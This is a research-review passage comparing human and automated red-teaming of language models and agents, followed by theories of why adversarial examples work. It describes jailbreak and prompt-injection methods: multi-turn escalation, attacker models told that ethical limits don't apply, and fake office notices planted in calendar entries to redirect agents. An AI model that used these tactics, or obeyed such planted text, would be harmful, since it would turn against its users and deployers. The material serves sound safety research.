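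The choice of layer causes a similar problem, because the same prompt can move the activations a short distance in one layer and a long distance in another. At the last layer, a perturbation can make the model output almost any word, so nearly every model would fail the test. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one that worked well, usually an early one for text. Their results therefore show how well the method can work at a good layer, and a developer who picks a poor one should expect worse results.

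The position of the perturbation in the text also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations of tokens already in the prompt, but a suffix adds new tokens, so the inequality doesn't strictly cover it. A less compute-intensive defence by He and colleagues showed a related effect. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to its activations. GCG attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the defence covered only the last token, and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20. The defence also worked much worse in a late layer than in an early or middle one.

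The inequality also assumes that the search finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and a gradient-based search may miss it. He et al. tried to reduce computation by searching for perturbations on a trimmed copy of Pythia 1.4B and then training the full model on the results. With a quarter of the neurons removed from the relevant parts of the copy, the success rate of GCG attacks on the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. With half of them removed, it rose to 89%, almost as high as with no defence.

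Steps that keep the search realistic can also weaken it. Casper and colleagues' rule takes the usual range of activations from a batch of ordinary inputs, but gibberish suffixes have an unusually strong influence on a model's activations and may push some of them out of that range. Researchers can measure how far known suffixes and trojan triggers move the activations at the chosen layer and make the budget and range at least that large, though a new attack might move them further.

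## Human and automated red-teaming compared

Most red-teaming has to produce an input that someone could type, whether a person writes it or a program generates it, but a search of a model's activations does not. The programs that generate inputs all count as automated red-teaming, though they choose those inputs in very different ways.

Gradient searches such as GCG, and fuzzers that make random changes, need no knowledge of how people deceive each other. Other programs use a language model to write the attack. That model learned from human text, so it tends to start with tactics people already use.

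### Language models as attackers

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to attack another. They fine-tuned the attacker, which then needed only a one-sentence instruction, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each reply, gives its attacker more than 500 words of instructions. Such instructions usually assign the attacker a role, such as expert red-teaming assistant, and often tell it that ethical limits don't apply. Two related methods are Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones, and Crescendo, which starts with a harmless question and escalates over several turns.

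*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that runs TAP, Crescendo and similar attacks automatically. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout, TAP succeeded on 96% of its goals but needed an average of 25.4 trials per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo. Translating the request into another language first produced some of the most serious results.

A person's suggestion can still influence an automated attacker after it has been trained. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to pursue any attack goal stated in plain words. Its developers didn't train it to use languages other than English, but some of its attacks did because their starting prompts had mentioned changing language as a disguise.

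A language model attacker can also abandon human tactics if others score better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, one attacker was trained to make a model output a chosen phrase and was rewarded for raising that phrase's probability. It learned to repeat a string many times, which a person trying to deceive someone would not do. The researchers considered this a flaw in their scoring rather than a real success.

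### Scripts and manual attempts on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode. In each of its 30 language-model challenges, the user tries to make a model do something it shouldn't, such as reveal a secret string. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a script.

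The main result is a success rate of 69.5% of user–challenge pairs with automation and 47.6% without. A person who eventually solved a challenge counts as one success, however many attempts it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

| Approach | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Scripts and manual attempts | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual attempts only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |

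More than half of the "automated" pairs therefore included manual work. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so its advantage didn't come simply from users automating the easier ones. But users chose whether to automate, and those who were able and willing to write a script may be more skilled or more determined than the rest.

They also made many more attempts. An automated session contained 472.5 attempts on average and a manual one 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, the chances of at least one success would be

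8 attempts: 1 − 0.9803⁸ ≈ 15%,
472 attempts: 1 − 0.9803⁴⁷² > 99.9%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and some challenges are far harder than others. But the calculation shows that repeated attempts alone could produce a large gap, even if the scripts' messages were no better than the manual ones.

Nobody recorded which sessions used a script, so Mulla and colleagues had to guess from the logs. They began with simple rules, such as treating sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier and passed uncertain cases to two language models. One model labelled 580 sessions as automated and the other labelled 881. The researchers think they probably counted some manual sessions as automated. They all work for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in automated testing.

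Manual solutions were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. (The ratio is nearly eight, although the paper gives 5.2.) Mulla and colleagues warn that people rarely write a script for a problem they can solve in a few minutes. The results for single challenges are even less reliable. On one of the secret-string challenges, manual solutions took 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. On a challenge involving a hidden database table, the paper reports that scripts took half as long as manual attempts, but its table of results lists no manual solutions for it.

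Two successful attacks illustrate how the approaches differ. One user got a secret string on the twelfth manual attempt by presenting the request as a riddle game. On the database challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before succeeding with a message that misspelled the table's name. The model refused the request and then printed the table. A competent person who had just refused would not do that, so this was a nonhuman error, even though an ordinary misspelling triggered it. A human tester could have thought of the misspelling, but few would have kept trying for that long.

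The scripts in this study used brute force, pattern matching or gradual changes to earlier attempts. The success rates combine all three, so they don't show whether a language model chooses better attacks than random mutation does.

### People and a search on the same 29 scenarios

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares people more closely with one particular program. Both tried to break AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email, calendars and travel bookings. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, for example in a calendar entry, and tries to make the agent do something its user never asked for. The agents ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most with an added defence.

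The program worked as follows:

1. Keep a database of earlier attempts, sorted so that it retains good ones of different lengths and types.
2. Show some of them to a language model, along with the agent's responses and scores, and ask for eight new attempts.
3. Run each attempt and have another model score the result from 1 to 10.
4. Add the results to the database and repeat, for up to 800 queries.

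The researchers used a ten-point score because success or failure alone would not identify promising attempts, and the search would have become nearly random.

The human attackers were entrants in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. Their scores depended partly on using few tokens, which encouraged short attacks. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common.

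| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Two other individuals who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

There were only 29 scenarios, and the best individual succeeded in about two more than the search did. The researchers add that participants put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search followed the same routine each time. Participants also had a slightly harder goal because the competition required the agent to finish its user's task as well, although the comparison counts attacks that achieved only the attacker's goal.

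The collective result depends heavily on pooling. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search had one run. If each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would break

1 − 0.31³ ≈ 97%

of them. But if the nine scenarios that it failed on were beyond the method altogether, more runs would not help. The researchers expect that repeated runs would help considerably, because results varied a lot from run to run. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a large group of people beats one run of this search, and weak evidence that people are better attackers in general.

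The search also used tactics similar to people's. It tried encodings, other languages, poems and fake system logs, and the researchers write that "at a glance" they noticed no completely new strategy. Many of its successful texts read like office notices, telling the agent that some administrative step had to come first. A busy human assistant might fall for that too. The researchers could have missed something odd in a quick look at thousands of attempts, but they would probably have noticed if the search had found many strange triggers.

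The researchers compared people with a program that largely imitates people. They didn't run a gradient search on these scenarios, so their comparison can't show whether people would miss gibberish suffixes.

### Computer security, image classifiers and language models

The same researchers explain the strong human results by comparing three fields. In computer security, attackers use automated tools, but the best attacks still come mainly from human ingenuity, except on problems that reduce to a fairly simple search, such as fuzzing and password cracking. With image classifiers, an algorithm that follows the gradient needs little compute and breaks defences far more reliably than any person can.

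When researchers turned to language models, they expected the models to behave like image classifiers and built similar attacks. These attacks were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and expert humans often did better by creative trial and error. People are better equipped to attack language models than image classifiers because they have spent their lives using language to get what they want, whereas they can't see which pixels to change in an image.

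How well people do therefore depends on the target as well as the tester. KataGo seems closer to the image classifiers, since players had missed the ring exploit for years before a program found it.

### Attacks over several turns

People did even better in an earlier comparison by Li, Han and colleagues (2024), *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The researchers hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B with 240 harmful requests. Up to three people tried each request independently, for up to 30 minutes each, using only a chat window. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the three versions with public weights. Four of these attacks, including PAIR, used only the model's outputs, and the other two were the gradient searches AutoPrompt and GCG.

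On those three versions, people succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined, where a request counted as broken if any of the six worked. On the fourth, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different conditions.

The red-teamers also tried to recover biology knowledge from a model that had gone through RMU, one of the unlearning methods described earlier. Their success rate across the questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, although most of the red-teamers had no technical background in biology. They had no fixed time limit for this part and spent 240 hours on it in total.

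But the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message. The human red-teamers could send several, and 91.62% of their successful attacks on the harmful requests took more than one turn. The difference in success rates may therefore be due more to the extra turns than to human ingenuity. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated method most like what their red-teamers did, because its code was not yet available. They urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates, and suggest limiting people to one turn in a future study.

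Automated attackers can now hold conversations too. *X-Teaming* describes a later system of cooperating agents for multi-turn attacks, and its developers then released a safety-training dataset of 30,000 such conversations. The 2024 result is therefore out of date as a measure of what automation can do. But it still shows that automated tests can mislead if they all use the same format, since defences that looked nearly perfect against single messages failed against people who continued the conversation.

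*AutoRed* (2025) found the opposite. Human-written prompts mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, and automated ones succeeded more often. Its developers think the human prompts were too simple. One rival automated method did well with rare formats such as nested code and table completion, which may have been scarce in the models' safety training. The study probably compared finished prompts, whereas Li and colleagues' red-teamers could change their approach after a refusal. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

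### Will people keep up with more capable models?

Panfilov and colleagues studied how attacks by language models depend on the abilities of attacker and target. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models so that they would act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a method based on persuasion techniques. The researchers measured ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

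More capable models were better attackers, but an attacker's success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science questions, including psychology. This fits the idea that these attackers rely on tactics suited to people, though the researchers say the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

They turned these results into a forecast. For an attacker with score *a* and a target with score *t*,

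gap = ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)),
ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where *s* is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. They assume that a human red-teamer would score 0.898. The formula then gives a success rate of about 64% against a target that scores 0.80, 31% against one that scores 0.898, and 11% against one that scores 0.95.

The researchers didn't test any people for this forecast. An exam score may not reflect a person's skill at jailbreaking, and the researchers acknowledge that people keep learning and reuse tricks they have found. Participants in the 2025 competition also broke every scenario, including those with GPT-5, although pooling hundreds of people makes success much easier. The forecast is best read as a warning that humanlike attacks may become less effective, whether a person or a language model writes them. It provides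 little evidence about gradient search, which doesn't rely on outwitting the target in conversation, but Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that GCG also works less well on larger models in one family.

The study also suggests that an attacker's ideas can matter more than the feedback it receives. When the researchers used a different model to judge PAIR's attempts, the share of requests broken within 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge helped only in picking out the best attempt.

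### What a success rate counts

Comparisons between studies are less reliable than their percentages suggest. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines one paper that reported 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model and 89% for a simpler method, which changes the model's sampling settings instead of the prompt. GCG got one reply per request. The rival method got 392 and counted the request as broken if the most harmful-looking reply succeeded. If each reply had just a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success

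1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

of the time.

Repeating a request can be a strong attack. The same researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without disguising them. They collected 50 replies to each, at a setting that makes replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one about how adult performers manage their online presence. Even so, a search that makes many attempts per request needs to do better than repeating the request unchanged.

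Automatic judges create another problem, because they can make more mistakes on one kind of attack than on another. If *r* is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognizes) × *r* + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − *r*).

Suppose that two attacks both really succeed 20% of the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of real successes for each. It wrongly accepts 5% of failures for a plain-language attack but 20% for a gibberish suffix. The reported rates are

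plain language: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%,
gibberish: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 34%.

These numbers are invented, but some published attack success rates for suffixes may be too high. Gibberish may confuse a model into rambling replies that commonly used judges misclassify as harmful.

Even an accurate success rate may not show how varied the failures are. A method that succeeds on 90 of 100 requests with the same trick has found one weakness, while one that succeeds on only ten, each in a different way, may have found ten. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to address this by requiring the search to cover several categories of threat instead of settling on one family of prompts. It reports finding new vulnerabilities after other methods had stopped doing so, though people may already know about failures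 that are new to a program.

### Which search finds which failures

The table combines these studies with the earlier evidence on suffixes and glitch tokens. "Not reported" means only that none of this work reports it.

| Failure | People | Search by a language model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks over several turns | Found first | Yes, with methods designed for it | Not reported |
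| Past-tense framing | Found first | Yes, in some later methods | Not reported |
| False notices and invented procedures | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Encodings and look-alike characters | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Gibberish suffixes | Not reported | Yes, after training on existing suffixes | Yes |
| Glitch tokens | By accident, while studying embeddings | Not reported | Yes, though testing every token also works |

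The first two rows are based largely on Panfilov and colleagues' summary of earlier research. They credit both strategies to people but also list them among the tactics that language-model attackers use. People probably discovered the strategies and then built them into the programs. People's advantage here may be in inventing tactics, since a program can use a tactic once somebody has described it.

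The gibberish row matters most to the claim that people miss some failures, but no head-to-head study tests it directly. Li and colleagues came closest, because they ran GCG and AutoPrompt on the same requests as their red-teamers. People succeeded more often, but gradient search could still have broken some requests that people failed on. Even when both broke the same request, the suffix may have exploited a different weakness from the one people found.

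A better test would give people and programs the same models, time and feedback, then sort the successful attacks by how they work. Li and colleagues have already released some of the data needed, 537 successful conversations, each labelled with its main tactic and the time it took. Someone could apply the same tactic labels to the successful attacks from PAIR, Crescendo and GCG and count the attacks that fit none of the labels.

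## What causes these failures

Most general theories of why attacks work come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. It is less clear how far the theories apply to suffixes, glitch tokens or Go.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a geometric explanation. Suppose part of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. For *n* pixels and weights of average size *m*,

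change in the total = ε × *m* × *n*.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and *m* is 0.02. The total then changes by 0.02 in an image of 100 pixels and by 2 in an image of 10,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect in the larger image is only about 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, so random noise is a poor way to find these failures.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common neural network designs, though more complicated than a single sum, behave much like one because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with a one-step attack that shifts every pixel by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read the digits.

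The theory predicts that attacks on one network will also work on others trained for the same task, because those networks learn similar weights. It also predicts that networks whose units respond only to inputs close to a particular point will resist attacks. One such network still misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%.

By the same reasoning, a linear model should be confident about nonsense inputs, because it tends to become more confident the further an input lies from its training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to an ordinary network, it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, while the network with local units never did.

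Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the borders. If the theory's main assumption, linearity, held strictly, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this and found them in different regions, with more borders in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small effects can still add up across several regions, so a looser version of the theory remains possible, but excessive linearity no longer looks like a full explanation.

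### Useful patterns that people can't see

The geometric account does not explain why a network learns weights that make it vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

In their definition, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is

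useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0,
robustly useful if the average of min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over all the changes δ that the attacker may make. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Suppose the shape of an animal's ears has an average of 0.8, and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. That leaves 0.7, so the feature is robust. A faint texture that averages 0.3 and can drop by 0.5 ends up at −0.2, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network has reason to use both.

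To find out whether such features exist, the researchers trained a network on images that all look mislabelled:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and change the pixels slightly until the classifier assigns the image to it.
3. Label the image with the target class. A person might see a dog with the label "cat".
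4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". They also repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
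|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that had learned the visible shapes would classify ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. This network must instead have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps identify real cats.

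This theory also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks built for the original classifier.

### Replies to the experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill, collects six comments on the paper and its authors' answers. Two of the commenters were sceptical at first but reproduced the main result independently.

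Gabriel Goh suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), he trained a simple classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so these traces explain part of that result. (He compares this with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure; the matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.) With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the traces don't explain the more important result.

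A second objection was that the tiny changes might not be necessary. Wallace (*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, 2019) briefly trained a network, had it label its own training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. The original researchers replied that a network can pass on useful features this way only if it has learned them. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass a frog, and another network trained on that mistake can still learn the real association between green backgrounds and frogs.

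In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) showed that not every adversarial example relies on useful features. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks on that network. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the resulting network scored only 2.5% on normal images.

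He also built a dataset with no brittle pattern. The images are nearly all black or all white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a large network, trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust early in training, so in this case overfitting caused the weakness.

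Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that some adversarial examples are bugs, and claim only that fixing bugs won't remove the rest. Nakkiran's result supports them in one respect, because the attacks that taught a new network nothing also failed to transfer. The remaining dispute is over what counts as a feature. Nakkiran calls the formal definition vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one with the same values on all real data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because the original experiment extracted them only from networks trained on labelled images.

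### More features than dimensions

Another theory is that the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned. Here a feature is a property that the network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may have to represent thousands of features, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works because an ordinary input activates only a few features.

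If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction **v**ᵢ, and every direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature *j* is

reading = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ), summed over all the other features.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features 120 degrees apart. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. Activating one feature therefore shifts the reading of each of the others by −0.5.

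| Strengths of the three features | Readings |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, a network that treats negative readings as zero gets the right result. In the second row, the first feature is as strong as it was in the first, but its reading has fallen by more than half. In the third row, all three features have vanished from the readings. Ordinary inputs may never activate all three features together, but an attacker can search for an input that does.

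An attacker has many more overlaps to use in a larger network. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with a target by 0.1, activating each at a strength of only 0.05 raises the target's reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. This is the same sum as in the geometric account, but over features instead of pixels.

### Superposition in toy models and image networks

The best evidence comes from toy models, in which researchers know every feature and can control how tightly a network packs them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on attacks, in turn, made them store fewer features.

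Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict attacks. Their toy network received evidence for several classes and had to pick the class with the most. They used the directions of the features to calculate the most damaging change to the input, then ran an ordinary gradient attack. The calculated change and the one the attack found pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random changes scored 0. When the researchers gave the network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attempts to attack it succeeded.

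The share of attacks that transferred between networks depended on how often features occurred together in the training data. When features were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% with strongly correlated features, because separately trained networks learned almost the same arrangement.

The evidence from image networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they compared versions trained to be more or less robust. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first one's activations from a short list of features. Its reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the theory of Ilyas and colleagues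 may offer one, because a network trained to ignore brittle patterns has fewer features to store.

Stevinson and colleagues forced superposition on image classifiers by narrowing the layer before the final answer. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", and the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But the network with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the overlaps predicted little, so something else probably contributed. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and that the mechanism probably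 varies with the attack and the model.

### Which explanation fits which failure

These experiments used toy models and image classifiers, so applying them to the other failures takes some guesswork.

Gibberish suffixes have the most in common with adversarial images, because a gradient search builds both. The geometric account fits the suffixes only loosely, since they change whole tokens rather than making tiny adjustments, and linear estimates are unreliable for changes that large. Useful but brittle patterns explain some of the earlier triggers well, such as the word "nobody", which was associated with contradiction in the training data. They could also explain why suffixes built on Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked on GPT models. Suffixes that fail on other models look more like Nakkiran's bugs, although a poor search could also produce them. Superposition might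 explain how a meaningless string can influence the model's attention so strongly.

If under-training causes glitch tokens, we don't need any of these theories to explain them. The model hasn't packed useful features into a small space, though the tokens' similar embeddings may look like superposition.

The Go exploit is different again because it relies on positions that rarely came up in self-play. David Wu suspects that the network passes a count of liberties from stone to stone. Such a method resembles a useful but brittle feature, since it works on almost every group but fails on rings. In the position that Tseng and colleagues built, changing one stone corrected the program's estimate. However, a Go player can see why that stone matters, whereas the changes in an adversarial image are invisible to people.

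The three failures may well have separate causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. For example, better training data for rare tokens would probably not reduce the failures caused by suffixes.

### Experiments that would tell the theories apart

Researchers could adapt the mislabelling experiment to text to study suffixes. They would add a different machine-built trigger to each of many film reviews, label each review with the classifier's wrong answer, and train a new classifier on these reviews. If the new classifier did well on ordinary reviews, the triggers would contain patterns that really do predict sentiment, but if it did badly, they would look more like bugs. Researchers could also adapt Nakkiran's method to search for suffixes that work on one chatbot but fail on several copies trained from different random starting points.

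To test whether superposition causes these failures, researchers would need language models trained on the same text with different numbers of dimensions. If overlap between features is the main cause, suffixes should be harder to find in wider models. Wider models also differ in general ability, so researchers would also need to check whether successful suffixes activate many unrelated features and whether suppressing those features stops the attack.

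The explanation for glitch tokens is easier to test. A developer could find a model's glitch tokens, add ordinary sentences that use half of them to its training text, and continue training. If under-training is the cause, those tokens should start working and the other half should mostly stay broken.

Besides training KataGo against varied opponents, researchers could test Wu's idea about counting by training a simple program to read the number of liberties from KataGo's activations. They would then compare closed rings with nearly identical groups that have one stone missing. If the network counts some liberties twice, the program's estimate should jump when the ring closes. If the estimate stays accurate, the mistake must arise later, when the network judges whether the ring is in danger.

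## Alien cognition or unfamiliar inputs

People who see these failures often conclude that AI systems perceive or reason in a way quite unlike ours. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system makes errors that a competent person would not make.
2. The errors are systematic, meaning that they recur on similar inputs.
3. Systematic errors show how a system represents its inputs, including which ones it treats as alike.
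4. Therefore the system represents its inputs differently from us.

A simpler explanation is that the system had little experience with that kind of input. A British visitor to France who looks the wrong way before crossing the road makes a systematic error that no local would. But his eyes and brain work like everyone else's, and practice usually corrects the habit.

To decide between these explanations, we need a testable definition of "alien." A system's representations are alien for a task if it keeps making errors that people don't make, even when both have the same information, the same limits and comparable experience of the relevant inputs. The claim is false if people make the same errors under those conditions, or if a reasonable number of examples eliminates the system's errors. By this definition, a system can be alien at one task but not another, and people may understand an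 alien error once someone explains it.

### Which person, under which conditions?

The first premise depends on what counts as an error. In Go, the rules determine this, and whether a string has been copied correctly is nearly as clear. For photographs, the usual standard is the label a person would give. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) warn against defining an error as any departure from human judgement, because people could then never be fooled.

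The premise also depends on the person we have in mind, and we often imagine someone unrealistically competent. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging a nonhuman against this inflated standard "anthropofabulation". A tired clerk makes mistakes that a rested one would not, but we don't treat those mistakes as evidence of an alien mind.

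Psychologists who study infants and animals deal with this problem by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in particular conditions. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show where an unsupported object floats than at one where the object rests on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. They may drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

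The same approach can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words but never the grammar. This gave them better grounds for saying that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits them. Researchers have tried all three with image classifiers.

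### Guessing a machine's labels

An image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, often 1,000, with no option for "none of these". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, put people in a similar position by showing them images that had fooled classifiers, such as an abstract pattern that one network labelled "bagel", and asking them to guess the machine's answer.

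Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. A year later, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average share of images on which participants agreed with the machine. The two measures give very different impressions.

| Images and choices | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
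|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns; machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Patterns; machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 62% |
| Patterns; 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Noise like television static; eight images | 12.5% | 81% | 29% |
| Altered handwritten digits; nine digits | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise; two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Altered 3D objects; two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

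With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. By that method, a group of blindfolded people would score

26.4% + ½ × 37.2% ≈ 45%.

None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on at least half of the images. Still, 10% agreement is nearly five times the chance rate, and reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that agreement was still significantly above chance in the reanalysis.

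Dujmović and colleagues then investigated why people's choices agreed with networks' labels. One network confidently labelled a bright orange curve "volcano". People might pick "volcano" over three random labels because lava is orange. When the researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve, people had much less reason to pick "volcano". Across ten images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with closer ones, where chance was 25%. With static-like images that the researchers generated, agreement was at chance.

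They also tested 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a random person and a random network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were close. People agreed with each other more than with the networks, so they weren't just guessing.

The researchers picked the closer labels because they would tempt a person, which made the test harder for people. But the networks chose among all 1,000 labels, including the tempting ones, and were still more than 99% confident. It seems that people notice some of the same features as the networks, such as colour and repeated lines, but that these features only narrow the answer to a group of possible labels.

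A network's confidence in these images is less impressive than it looks, because a search generated each image to produce that confidence. Zhou and Firestone add that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier that has to pick a label can't express this difference, so "bagel" may only mean that bagel is the closest match.

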